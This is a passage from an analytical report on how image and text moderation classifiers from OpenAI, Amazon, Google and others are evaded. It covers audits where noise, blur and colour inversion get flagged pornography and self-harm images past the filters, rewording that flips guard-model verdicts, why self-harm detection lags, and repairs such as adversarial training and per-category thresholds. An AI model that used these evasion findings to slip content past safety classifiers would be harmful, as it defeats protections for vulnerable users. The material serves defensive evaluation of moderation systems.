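The researchers included Hateful Memes to test content whose meaning depends on both the picture and the words printed on it. They conclude that multimodal content is especially vulnerable. Their evidence is weak, because OpenAI's model doesn't check images for hate and must have flagged the 1,337 memes for something else.

The memes also contain little else that the model should flag, since Facebook's researchers had left out nudity, suicidal content and calls to violence. Many of the flags may therefore be false alarms or borderline cases, such as a harmless joke printed over a picture of a weapon, and an edit that removed such a flag might have corrected a mistake.

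To measure how well a model resists disguised hate, an evaluator would need to test a service with a hate category for images, such as Microsoft's, and count only memes that people had judged hateful.

### Self-harm, sexual content and violence

Alecci and colleagues also split the UnsafeBench results by harm category, averaging the ASR over all the edits at a range of similarity limits. Self-harm images had the highest ASR at every limit, followed by sexual content. Violence had the lowest ASR at most limits.

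This is the audit's most direct evidence that evasion success depends on the type of harm, but it is less certain than the size of the audit suggests. The researchers don't say how many of the 704 flagged images belong to each category, and UnsafeBench has only 185 images labelled as harmful in its self-harm category, far fewer than for violence or sexual content. If OpenAI's model flagged 55% of them, the self-harm result would be based on about 102 images, and the margin of error at an ASR of 35% would be about 9 percentage points. If the model flagged only a quarter of them, the margin would be about 14 points.

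The large number of queries doesn't solve this problem, because most of them are different edits of the same pictures. Self-harm came first at every similarity limit, but that adds little evidence, because a few dozen unusually fragile images would raise its rate at every limit.

The audit also doesn't show which decisions changed, because the researchers used omni-moderation's overall flag, not its separate flag for self-harm. The model may have flagged some of the self-harm images as violence. If an edit removed an image's self-harm flag but left a violence flag in place, the audit would still count the image as caught, even though a service that uses the self-harm flag to offer help would have lost the information it needed.

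Some of the self-harm images in the audit may not show self-harm. The category also contains 809 pictures that Qu and colleagues labelled safe, and the audit includes any of these that the model flagged. The violence category has 554 such pictures and the sexual category has 371, so false alarms could affect the self-harm result most.

The averaging also makes the plot harder to interpret. The colour edits have no similarity limit, so if the average includes them, they add the same amount at every point, which would be almost 10 percentage points over the whole UnsafeBench subset. At strict limits, where blur and noise are weak, the ranking may mostly reflect how each category responds to changed colours.

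A table showing the number of flagged images in each category and the result of each edit would settle several of these questions. The researchers have released their experimental material, so others may be able to calculate these figures. Until then, the ranking is a reason to test self-harm images separately, but not a reliable estimate of how much weaker their protection is.

### How strong an edit has to be

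In a last experiment, Alecci and colleagues returned to the LSPD images and looked for the weakest version of each adjustable edit that got an image past OpenAI's model:

minimum strength = the lowest tested strength at which a flagged image passes

They divided this by the highest strength they tested for that edit, so the result lies between 0 and 1. The median was around 0.4 for both kinds of noise. Some images passed after very slight changes, while others needed much stronger ones.

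The table shows how many of the 912 flagged images passed at one or more of the strengths tested.

| Edit | Passed at some strength | Never passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 912 (100%) | 0 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 908 (99.56%) | 4 |
| Gaussian blur | 813 (89.14%) | 99 |
| Box blur | 784 (85.96%) | 128 |

The researchers conclude that low or moderate strengths are often enough, which is true relative to the range they chose to test. If they had tested noise up to twice the strength, the same median would have been 0.2, and the edit would have looked twice as easy. The medians also leave out images that never passed, which makes blur look more effective than it was.

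This experiment did not limit how much an edited picture could differ from the original, so the earlier rate of 30.37% for salt-and-pepper noise is a better guide to how many recognisable pictures would pass. The true rate could be higher or lower, depending on what people can still recognise.

### The auditors' conclusion

Alecci and colleagues conclude that companies shouldn't treat a commercial moderation service as a security boundary on its own. They stress that someone can apply these edits to thousands of pictures with free software, while a service may have to pay for repeated checks, additional classifiers or human reviewers. They recommend combining several signals, regularly testing the system with realistic edits and sending uncertain or high-risk cases for further review.

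The pornography results alone support this conclusion. Each service passed more than 270 of the images it had previously flagged once they had salt-and-pepper noise, which can be added without any knowledge of the model. Even if people could recognise only half of those noisy pictures, a service with no other protection would let through well over 100 recognisable images in every 1,000. The conclusion applies to the three services as they were in mid-2026.

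The audit provides less evidence on the researchers' original question, whether foundation models have made image moderation more robust. Amazon and Google don't disclose enough about their models to show whether the design resembles that of OpenAI's, and the audit has no older OpenAI image classifier for comparison. It shows that a service built on a foundation model is still easy to evade with simple edits, but not whether it is easier or harder to evade than its predecessors.

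## Why results for self-harm differ from those for violence

In the July 2026 audit of image services, simple edits got self-harm images past OpenAI's model more often than sexual or violent ones. At least five explanations are possible. The model may score self-harm images too low to reach the threshold. Its developers may have had too few examples to train it on. People may disagree about which images show self-harm. The correct label may depend on context, since the same scar can appear in a post that promotes self-harm, an account of recovery, a work of art or a news report. Or the model may detect the injury but score it as violence.

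If the threshold is the cause, a customer can change it in minutes, but if the cause is a gap in the training data, fixing it requires new images and a new model.

### 1,500 generated images and three classifiers

In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) provide results that help to test these explanations. They had a language model turn news captions into prompts for five kinds of harm. They ran these prompts and the original captions through five openly available image generators with the external safety filters switched off. They sampled 1,500 images for human rating, 50 from each generator for each kind of harm and for the original captions.

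Eight annotators rated the images for all five harms on a scale of "no", "mild", "moderate" and "extreme", and each image received at least four ratings. The researchers averaged the ratings and counted an image as harmful if the average was "mild" or higher, so one image could count as both violence and self-harm.

They then tested OpenAI's moderation model, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma 2 at a threshold of 0.5. Nobody had altered the images to evade a filter, so the results show what the classifiers miss without any attempt at evasion. Each table cell gives precision, recall and AUC-ROC. The number of harmful images is derived from the reported rates.

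| Category | Harmful images | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 516 | 93.4% / 68.6% / 0.94 | 93.7% / 63.4% / 0.81 | 59.3% / 37.2% / 0.79 |
| Sexual content | 184 | 98.2% / 30.4% / 0.92 | 64.7% / 70.7% / 0.83 | 10.0% / 20.1% / 0.50 |
| Self-harm | 94 | 93.3% / 14.9% / 0.95 | 17.5% / 64.9% / 0.71 | 9.4% / 58.5% / 0.68 |
| Hate speech | 234 | 3.5% / 4.3% / 0.49 | 100% / 6.8% / 0.53 | 22.4% / 56.0% / 0.64 |
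| Stereotypes | 183 | 5.2% / 8.2% / 0.47 | 0% / 0% / 0.49 | 9.9% / 31.7% / 0.46 |

OpenAI's model caught 354 of the 516 violent images but only 14 of the 94 self-harm images. The gap is too large to be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for recall are 65 to 72% for violence and 7 to 22% for self-harm.

Rekognition and ShieldGemma 2 found far more of the self-harm images, but also flagged many other images. Rekognition's rates imply about 349 flags for self-harm, the same number as for violence. Amazon places its self-harm label under graphic violence, so the researchers may have also counted every violence label as a flag for self-harm. ShieldGemma 2's rates imply about 585 flags each for self-harm, hate and stereotypes. The self-harm results for these two models may therefore not come from separate self-harm scores, and only OpenAI's result is clear enough to test the explanations.

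Another reason to doubt the ShieldGemma 2 figures is that the model did no better than guessing on sexual content, although it had done much better on sexual images in its developers' tests. Generated images may be harder to classify, but the model may also have been set up differently.

Rekognition's AUC-ROC figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's either. Because of its default threshold of 50%, the service may give a tester little more than a yes or no. In that case:

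AUC-ROC of a yes-or-no answer = (recall + share of harmless images passed) / 2

For violence, the average of 63.4% and 97.8% is 0.81, the reported figure. Scores below 50% might have shown that Rekognition ranks images better than its AUC-ROC suggests.

### Self-harm scores and the threshold

OpenAI's model has an AUC-ROC of 0.95 for self-harm and 0.94 for violence, so it ranks self-harm images above other images as reliably as it ranks violent ones. But it gives most self-harm images scores below 0.5. This combination is the best evidence for the threshold explanation. The pattern is milder for sexual content, where the AUC-ROC is 0.92 and recall is 30.4%.

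Hate speech and stereotypes are different because most AUC-ROC scores are near 0.5, which means no threshold would separate harmful images from harmless ones. Only ShieldGemma 2's 0.64 for hate is clearly better than guessing. OpenAI's model has no hate score for images, so the researchers say they used its highest score in any available category. But the reported rates imply fewer than 300 flags for hate, while the model flagged about 379 images for violence alone, so the calculation must have left something out. In any case, OpenAI's 0.49 shows that scores for other harms don't identify hateful images, and it doesn't measure how well a hate detector performs.

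A low self-harm score needn't be a deliberate choice by OpenAI. The company says it calibrated its scores to match the chance that an item breaks its policies, and that chance depends on how common the harm is. The relation is simplest in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

log-odds of harm = log-odds from how common the harm is + strength of the evidence in the item

In a random sample of text that OpenAI used in 2022, 0.48% was violent and 0.09% concerned self-harm. At those rates, a calibrated classifier that gave a violent text a score of 0.70 would give an equally clear self-harm text only 0.30. A single threshold of 0.5 would therefore require stronger evidence for self-harm than for violence. If images follow a similar pattern, calibration alone could produce a large gap in recall, especially in a test where 6% of the images show self-harm, which is probably far more than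 on most services.

Sexual content was more common than violence in the 2022 sample, yet the model caught a much smaller share of the sexual images here than of the violent ones, so rarity doesn't explain everything. The 2022 sample also contained only text.

### Why a score near the threshold makes evasion easy

Suppose an edit lowers an image's log-odds by 1. An image that scored 0.95 drops to 0.87, so the classifier still flags it at a threshold of 0.5. An image that scored 0.60 drops to 0.36 and is no longer flagged, because its original score was closer to the threshold.

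An edit of this size removes the flag from every image that scored between 0.50 and about 0.73. If all images lose the same amount, the attack success rate (ASR) depends only on how many flagged images are in that range:

ASR = flagged images with scores from 0.50 to 0.73 / all flagged images

When recall is low in a category, many of its flagged images often score just above the threshold, because only the highest-scoring images reach it. This illustration assumes that the log-odds in each category follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, centred to match the recall in OpenAI's results. An edit that lowered every log-odds by 1 would then have an attack success rate (ASR) of about 28% for violence and 59% for self-harm. The classifier would seem twice as easy to fool about self-harm, even though the edit lowered the log-odds equally in both categories.

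The audit's results fit this pattern. It found evasion easiest for self-harm, then sexual content, then violence, which is also the order from lowest to highest recall in the table. But three categories would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, and the two studies used different images. The bell curves are also an assumption, because Giakoumoglou and colleagues don't report the scores of the 14 self-harm images that OpenAI's model caught. All 14 might have scored above 0.95.

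### Too few training images

Self-harm images are hard to collect, as LlavaGuard's developers found. OpenAI doesn't say how many it used to train its current moderation model, so outsiders can test only indirectly whether a shortage of these images explains why results for self-harm differ from those for violence.

A model trained on too few examples of self-harm should separate it poorly from other content, which would lower its AUC-ROC. An AUC-ROC of 0.95 is therefore evidence against a severe shortage of training examples. It doesn't rule out a milder one, because a model can rank images correctly even when its confidence is low for all of them.

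Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that moderation models do worse on generated images because their developers trained them mostly on real ones. OpenAI's results on the full set of generated images allow a rough check of this. The table compares, only for images made from self-harm prompts, the share of the sample that people rated as self-harm with the share of the full set that OpenAI's model flagged as self-harm.

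| Generator | Rated as self-harm by people | Flagged by OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 60.0% | 12.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 58.0% | 5.9% |
| Juggernaut-XL | 28.0% | 2.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 22.0% | 1.5% |
| AbsoluteReality | 4.0% | 0.5% |

The model flagged far too few self-harm images from every generator, so no single generator explains the low recall. It came closest to flagging enough with FLUX.1-dev, whose harmful images people most often rated as clearly realistic. This fits the suggestion that unfamiliar-looking images are part of the problem. However, the study's violent images all came from the same generators, and the model caught 68.6% of them. A lack of generated images in training could therefore explain the gap between the categories only if it reduced recall more for self-harm than for violence.

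### Labels on which people disagree

Mistakes in the labels are unlikely to explain many of the classifier's apparent misses on self-harm images in this study, because annotators agreed on self-harm almost as well as on violence. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.80 for self-harm and 0.85 for violence, compared with 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate speech.

The agreement figure for self-harm may be misleadingly high. Most of the 1,500 images came from prompts unrelated to self-harm, and those images are easy to agree on. Agreement could be much lower on the images made from self-harm prompts alone. The eight annotators also shared a Greek cultural background, so a more varied group might have disagreed more.

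But the researchers repeated their analysis with "mild" images counted as safe, which provides a better test. An image was mild if it took some interpretation to connect it with the harm. That left 61 self-harm images, of which OpenAI's model caught 12 (19.7%). For violence, recall rose to 78.3%. The gap between the categories grew slightly, so mild images can't have caused it.

People rated about 40 images as extreme for self-harm. OpenAI's model caught at most 12 of them, so it missed at least 28. The researchers also describe self-harm images that passed all three classifiers even though the theme was unmistakable.

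### Injuries that count as violence

OpenAI defines violence as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, and self-harm as content that promotes, encourages or depicts acts of self-harm. A picture of a self-inflicted wound can fit both definitions. A classifier can recognise the injury from the body alone, but it may also need evidence of who caused the injury to recognise self-harm.

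People had the same difficulty with the generated images. They rated 71.9% of the images from self-harm prompts as violent but only 34.5% as self-harm, so more than a third looked violent to them but not like self-harm.

OpenAI's model was even more likely to flag images from self-harm prompts as violence rather than self-harm. In the full set, it flagged an average of 56% of these images as violence and fewer than 5% as self-harm. Many of the 80 self-harm images it missed in the rated sample may therefore have been flagged as violence. If so, only a service that relies on the self-harm flag would have let them through.

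This could also affect the audit's results, because the auditors used OpenAI's overall flag. If the model flags many self-harm images only because of their violence scores, and those scores tend to be lower than those of ordinary violent images, a small edit would be enough to remove the flag.

However, the model can evidently distinguish self-harm from other violence to a considerable extent, so its self-harm score can't be just a weaker copy of its violence score. At least 422 of the violent images in the sample did not show self-harm. If the model had ranked self-harm images randomly among those, its AUC-ROC for self-harm could not have exceeded about 0.85, even with no mistakes on the nonviolent images. To reach 0.95, it must have ranked self-harm images above other violent images in at least four out of five comparisons. But this ability rarely raises the self-harm score above 0.5.

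### When the meaning depends on context

OpenAI's definition of violence covers a frame from a war film, whatever the film's purpose. Its self-harm category also covers depictions, but a company moderating images often needs to know more than whether an image depicts self-harm. It may want to remove a picture that encourages self-harm, leave up a painting of it, and offer support to someone who posts a picture of a fresh injury.

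A model trained to allow art, news and recovery posts might learn to give ambiguous self-harm images low scores. The generated images are poorly suited to testing this because the prompts asked for images that promoted self-harm. They do suggest that self-harm images require more interpretation than violent ones, since about 35% of the self-harm images were mild, compared with 16% of the violent ones. But recall was also low on the clearer self-harm images, which shows that ambiguity within the picture is only a small part of the problem.

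An evaluator could test the effect of context by pairing the same picture with two captions, one encouraging self-harm and the other describing recovery. A model that gave both pairs the same score would be ignoring the caption. Without a caption, even a person couldn't tell the two cases apart.

### A smaller and less consistent gap in text

OpenAI's model can also do worse on self-harm in text. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested three filters on 1,800 messages that language models wrote to resemble real chats with a health service. Half described a crisis, and two clinicians checked every label. Most of the researchers work for Verily, a health company that developed one of the filters. The table shows the share of crisis messages each filter flagged.

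| Type of crisis | OpenAI omni-moderation | NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Verily's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence towards others | 91.6% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Self-harm | 70.2% | 84.0% | 93.9% |
| Suicide | 67.5% | 76.2% | 94.4% |

For OpenAI's and NVIDIA's filters, any flag counted as a detection, so a self-harm message that OpenAI's model labelled as violence would not count as a miss. Confusion between the two categories therefore can't explain these results. Ambiguity is also an unlikely explanation, because 91% of the crisis messages were explicit. All three filters did best on violence, possibly because the violent messages in this set were easier to detect.

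Other texts show little or no gap. In the test by Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's model caught almost equal shares of the unaltered messages about violence and self-harm. Nelson and colleagues also tested OpenAI's model on 794 messages from an NVIDIA collection about suicide and self-harm, and it caught 88.2% of the crises. The gap in text therefore depends on which messages a tester chooses. These results include only flags, not scores, so no one can yet say whether the threshold causes the gap.

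Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, found the opposite error. A psychiatrist used a four-level scale to rate 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. The lowest level covered posts without clear personal risk, such as offers of support, and the highest covered attempts and immediate danger. When the researchers used OpenAI's model to sort the posts into these levels, it put too many at the highest. Its F1, averaged over the four levels, was only 0.395.

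This doesn't contradict the image results, because an OpenAI score measures confidence. A post that expresses a wish to die can get a very high score even if the writer has no plan and is in no immediate danger, so reading the score as severity would rate the post too high. The model did better at separating the two lower levels from the two higher ones, with an F1 of 0.860, but a program that put every post in the higher group would have scored 0.787.

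The same study offers some evidence that disputed labels don't explain the results for text. Three psychiatrists independently rated 20 of the posts, and their ratings never differed by more than one level. The sample is small, but this suggests that trained people with a clear scale can agree about self-harm.

### The scores alleged in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam, who had used ChatGPT for months, died by suicide. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, makes specific claims about OpenAI's moderation scores. Neither the complaint nor OpenAI's reported answer includes court findings on these claims, so they remain allegations.

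The parents allege that OpenAI's systems scored every message and image their son sent, and flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, including 181 that scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. They say flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that the systems never stopped a conversation.

If these figures are right, slightly more than half of the flags (196) were for messages that scored 50% or less. A system that acted only on scores above 90% would have acted on 23 messages, or 6% of those flagged. The weekly count may have been a clearer warning than most individual scores.

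The complaint also says that OpenAI's systems had recognised injuries in photographs he uploaded earlier. It alleges that the last image showed preparations for suicide but received a score of 0% for self-harm. OpenAI's moderation model does score images for self-harm, so this would not be the automatic zero that the model returns for categories it can't assess. A single case can't show how often such misses happen, and the complaint doesn't establish why this one happened. One possible reason is that a photograph of an object alone may show no injury or act, and its meaning may be clear only from earlier messages.

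The parents cite OpenAI's claim that its model detects self-harm with up to 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy is a poor guide when harmful content is rare. If 0.2% of items concern self-harm, a program that flags nothing is 99.8% accurate. In the test by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, OpenAI's model correctly judged whether 94.6% of the images showed self-harm, but it missed 80 of the 94 that did.

OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In a court filing, it called the death a tragedy and said the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. These points concern the cause of his death, not the alleged scores.

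On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a general account of its safeguards, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. This gives some support to the threshold explanation, although the statement wasn't limited to self-harm or to images. OpenAI also said that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In May 2026, it announced changes meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that develops over time, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

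### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing evidence is the full set of scores for each category before and after an edit, because each explanation predicts a different pattern in those scores.

| Explanation | Scores before the edit | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Scores too low for the threshold | Self-harm images score above most harmless ones but below 0.5 | Log-odds fall about as much as for violent images |
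| Too few training images | Scores for self-harm and harmless images overlap, mainly for unusual pictures | Log-odds fall further than for violent images, or less predictably |
| Disputed labels | Low scores are mainly for images on which annotators disagree | Most lost flags are for those images |
| Missing context | The same picture scores alike with a promotional and a recovery caption | Changing the caption hardly affects the score |
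| Overlap with violence | Self-harm images have low self-harm scores but high violence scores | The self-harm flag disappears while the violence flag often remains |

Several of these patterns could occur together. For example, a shortage of training images might cause low scores, which would make the images easy to disguise. But comparing log-odds would at least show whether edits lower self-harm scores more than violence scores, or whether self-harm scores were closer to the threshold to begin with.

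Giakoumoglou and colleagues keep their 1,500 images private to prevent misuse but may give vetted researchers access. Applying the audit's edits to those images would test the threshold explanation directly. The attack success rate for self-harm would be very uncertain, since only 14 of the 94 self-harm images were correctly flagged. The change in log-odds would be more informative because it uses all 94.

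### The cost of flagging people who seek help

Lowering a classifier's threshold would catch more self-harm images and messages, but it would also flag more people who need no intervention. OpenAI has a separate category for people who say they are harming themselves or intend to. So it may be correct to flag someone who asks for help, but the service may then respond wrongly, for example by deleting the post. Someone who describes their recovery doesn't clearly belong in that category, so flagging them is more likely to be a false alarm.

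Precision falls when harmful content is rare, so Nelson and colleagues project precision for several rates of crisis messages. The table applies their results to 100,000 messages, 1,000 of which describe a crisis.

| Filter | Error rates taken from | Crises found | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Verily's messages | 419 | 99 | 81% |
| OpenAI | NVIDIA's messages | 882 | 9,999 | 8% |
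| NVIDIA | Verily's messages | 759 | 24,156 | 3% |
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA's messages | 907 | 11,286 | 7% |
| Verily | Verily's messages | 990 | 792 | 56% |
| Verily | NVIDIA's messages | 982 | 13,959 | 7% |

The precision of OpenAI's model falls from 81% to 8% when the harmless messages come from NVIDIA's set instead of Verily's. Verily's are about subjects such as appointments, insurance and diet, and the model wrongly flagged one of 900. NVIDIA's come from a collection about suicide and self-harm, and the model wrongly flagged 40 of 397. A company that tests a filter only on everyday messages will underestimate how often it flags people who discuss mental health but are not in crisis. The 81% is also uncertain because it depends on a single false flag.

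Krishnan and colleagues explain that treating every disclosure as an emergency uses up crisis resources and subjects people at low risk to interventions they don't need, while giving everyone the same mild response may fail someone in immediate danger. Every post in their sample came from a forum about suicidal thoughts, but a quarter showed no clear personal risk. Some of that quarter came from people who were supporting others or worried about someone else.

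Self-harm flags can also have different consequences from violence flags. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it sent conversations about plans to harm others to human reviewers, who could refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. A company may therefore have good reason to use different thresholds for the two categories. But if it deletes posts or restricts accounts over self-harm flags, people who want support may turn to coded language, as some TikTok users already do. The classifier may then miss them when they are in danger.

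## Repairs and what they cost

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful content, but the classifier remains just as sensitive to changes in wording or colour. Developers can reduce that sensitivity by retraining the model. A service that can't retrain the model because it belongs to another company can still process the input before classification or add a second check afterwards.

### Training guard models to ignore wording

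Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how much guard models' scores change when a text has new wording but the same meaning. They tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 on chatbot replies. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote replies to prompts from ToxiGen, reworded them and discarded any version that it judged to differ in meaning. The guard models then gave every version a safety score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5. The main measure was:

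label flip rate = replies with at least one rewording that gets the opposite verdict / all replies

Ordinary rewording flipped less than 1% of a model's confident "safe" ratings (0.75 or more) but 36 to 75% of its confident "unsafe" ratings (0.25 or less), so it often got replies past a model that had first rated them unsafe.

The second range is rough because its percentages appear to come from very small groups, such as 5 of 14 replies for the lowest rate. Qwen was also an unreliable judge of meaning. When it was tested on sentence pairs that people had rated, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent, although a very strict confidence limit raised this to 92%. Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90 after one rewording changed "Don't let anyone in" to "Prevent any unauthorized access". The second sentence is arguably milder, so some of that rise may be correct.

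To reduce the flips, Pinneri and Louizos trained each model to give all versions of a reply the same score. The training is self-supervised, which means that it needs no human labels. The target comes from the model's own scores:

training loss = average distance between each version's score and the target

Training a model towards the mean of its scores can make it rate some harmful replies as safer than before. Suppose five versions of a harmful reply have safety scores of 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.37, so training towards it would raise the three lowest scores. The researchers' method instead converts the scores to log-odds and checks whether they are skewed. If a few are unusually high, as here, it trains towards the 25th percentile, which is 0.10. If a few are unusually low, it uses the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it uses a value slightly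 below the middle.

Using the mean as the target made the models' scores more consistent, partly because the models rated everything as safer, but it lowered accuracy. Using the median also lowered accuracy. The table shows the results with the skew-aware target. Accuracy was measured on BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot replies with human safety labels.

| Guard model (parameters) | Average flip rate, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
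|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion) | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8 billion) | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 billion) | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion) | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

The flip rates fell by about 58%. Each rate is a plain average across the confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe replies, regardless of group size. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, which the paper reports as a gain of about 2.5% relative to the starting accuracy. The smaller Granite model lost 0.1 points in these results, although another table in the paper shows a slight gain.

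Consistent scores aren't necessarily correct. Both ShieldGemma models remained below 50% accuracy after training, worse than a coin toss. Training can even spread a mistake. If a model recognises the harm in only one of five versions, the target will be a high safety score, and training will raise the one correctly low score to match the others.

The researchers also tested styles that were absent from the training data, such as legalese and pirate talk. After the repair, replies confidently rated unsafe flipped less often in all six models. But replies confidently rated safe flipped more often in three of them, and for the larger Granite model the rate rose from 19% to 27%. In those three models, the repair also caused more false alarms on harmless text in an unusual style.

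Training also changed how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. The average gap between the two shrank by about a third for Llama Guard, but grew from 0.047 to 0.089 for the smaller Granite model and from 0.087 to 0.127 for the larger one. A service that sends only uncertain cases to moderators would have to adjust its confidence thresholds after such a change. Pinneri and Louizos did not test the models against anyone searching for wording that would evade them.

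### Training on altered images

The usual method for images is adversarial training, in which developers alter some of the training pictures but keep the correct labels, so the model learns to classify them despite the changes. Fine-tuning one model on disguised text helped in a similar way but caused more false alarms. PerspectiveVision became more robust without any reported training on altered images.

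Attackers often have neither the defender's model nor its training images. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adversarial training is still worthwhile in that situation. The study trained 240 models for each of three everyday tasks: telling cats from dogs, bikes from motorbikes, and men from women. The models differed in architecture, class balance, training method and image source (Bing or Google). In nine of the ten training methods, altered pictures made up a fifth of the data. The study tested seven mathematical attacks and six simple edits, including noise, blur and colour inversion.

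They measured the benefit as follows:

attack mitigation rate = (ASR without adversarial training − ASR with it) / ASR without it

If training cuts an attack success rate (ASR) from 40% to 10%, the mitigation rate is 75%. If the ASR rises from 5% to 8%, the mitigation rate is −60%.

Adaptive training worked best, with a mitigation rate of up to 97%. It makes the alterations to the pictures stronger as training continues. Training on the simple edits gave smaller but steadier gains. Most methods hardly affected accuracy on unaltered pictures, though combining two mathematical attacks in training lowered the F1 score by 4.3% on average.

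In 20.5% of the tests, adversarial training made the model easier to fool. Most of these failures were probably small in absolute terms, because 73% of them involved attacks that had originally succeeded less than 20% of the time.

A difference in architecture between the attacker's and defender's models seems to matter more than a difference in data. The architectures differed in 81% of the cases where training backfired, but also in two thirds of all pairings. Adjusting for that, training backfired in roughly 25% of tests with different architectures and 12% of those with the same one. The source of the pictures made almost no difference to how often training backfired, perhaps because cat photographs from Bing and Google are much alike.

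A larger difference in data can cancel the benefit. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors of manipulated faces on one collection of pictures. They then attacked the detectors with pictures from that collection and from another made with a different face-swapping method. The table shows the share of attacked pictures that the detectors misjudged when the attacker's model had a different architecture from the detector's.

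| Altered pictures used in training | Same collection | Other collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 55.8% |
| One attack, made with the detector's own architecture | 34.2% | 59.9% |
| Three attacks, made with several architectures | 6.2% | 57.0% |

The second column includes mistakes the detectors would have made without an attack, and the detectors were already much less accurate on the other collection. Even so, training that nearly eliminated errors on familiar pictures gave no protection on unfamiliar ones. The training also worked less well against attacks it didn't include. When the attacker used the detector's own architecture and the researchers trained on only two of the three attacks, the third succeeded 30 to 36% of the time, compared with about 1% on average when they trained on all three.

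Neither study tested moderation classifiers, but a moderation service constantly receives new kinds of pictures, so the second column is closer to its situation than the first. A developer who retrains a classifier on inverted and noisy pornography should therefore also test it on violence and self-harm, and on edits not used in training.

### Checking several copies of an image

A service that can't retrain its classifier can normalise each picture, which means converting it to a more standard form, for example by smoothing out noise. It can then classify both the original and the processed copies.

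Some edits are easy to reverse. Inverting a negative restores the original colours, so a service can run its classifier on an inverted copy of every upload as well as the upload itself. This check should catch nearly all the negatives that got past Amazon's service in the 2026 audit, as long as saving the file has not changed the picture much. Channel swaps can also be reversed, but no processing can recover the exact colours of a greyscale picture or all the detail lost to blur.

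Processing an image can also help models read text hidden in it, as blurring and extra contrast did for GPT-4o. But shrinking profile photos helped Gemini and hurt Claude, so checking the original as well is safer.

These results are for one processed copy at a time, so they don't show what a service would gain by checking several together. The drawbacks are easier to estimate. Each extra copy needs another classification and is another chance to flag a harmless picture by mistake. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless copies, and its mistakes on different copies are independent, a service that checks five copies and blocks a picture when any one is flagged will block 9.6% of harmless pictures. The actual rate would probably be lower, because a classifier tends to make the same mistakes on copies of the same picture.

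### Category thresholds and second opinions

Using one threshold for every harm can make a good classifier less useful, as OpenAI's low self-harm scores suggest. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a score of 0.42, which may be high enough to act on for one kind of content but not for another.

Their method chooses all the thresholds together. It starts with a written rule, such as "block if the picture shows a child and either a weapon or violence", and a set of labelled examples. A program then looks for the thresholds that achieve:

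highest recall, with precision at or above a chosen minimum

The minimum precision can be set to that of human moderators, so that automatic decisions are at least as reliable as theirs. Son and colleagues report that the program takes a few seconds and outperforms earlier methods, including rules that moderation experts devised.

Edited content gets lower scores, so thresholds chosen on unaltered content may be too high for it. A service could include edited examples when it sets thresholds, but lowering them is only a partial repair, as the tests with harmful messages hidden in friendly reviews showed.

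Son and colleagues also describe two ways of dividing work between a model and moderators. For posts that users have reported, the model removes the clearest violations and people review the rest. For the much larger number of new posts, the model passes the clearly harmless ones and people review the rest. In the second arrangement, an edited post that the model confidently passes would never reach a person.

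A second classifier can help find such cases. Suppose a service checks 100,000 pictures, of which 1,000 are harmful but edited. Two classifiers each catch 70% of the harmful pictures and wrongly flag 2% of the others, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Harmful pictures blocked | Harmless pictures blocked | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either flags it | 910 | 3,920 | 0 |
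| Block only if both flag it | 490 | 40 | 0 |
| Block if both flag it, review if one does | 490 | 40 | 4,301 |

The last rule sends 420 more harmful pictures to moderators, who would have to look through about 3,900 harmless ones to find them. The second classifier would help less if it missed the same harmful pictures as the first, which may happen if both are built on the same foundation model.

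Alecci and colleagues tested each moderation service on its own, so their evasion rates don't show how much a second classifier or human review would help.

### Harmless images that trigger an alarm

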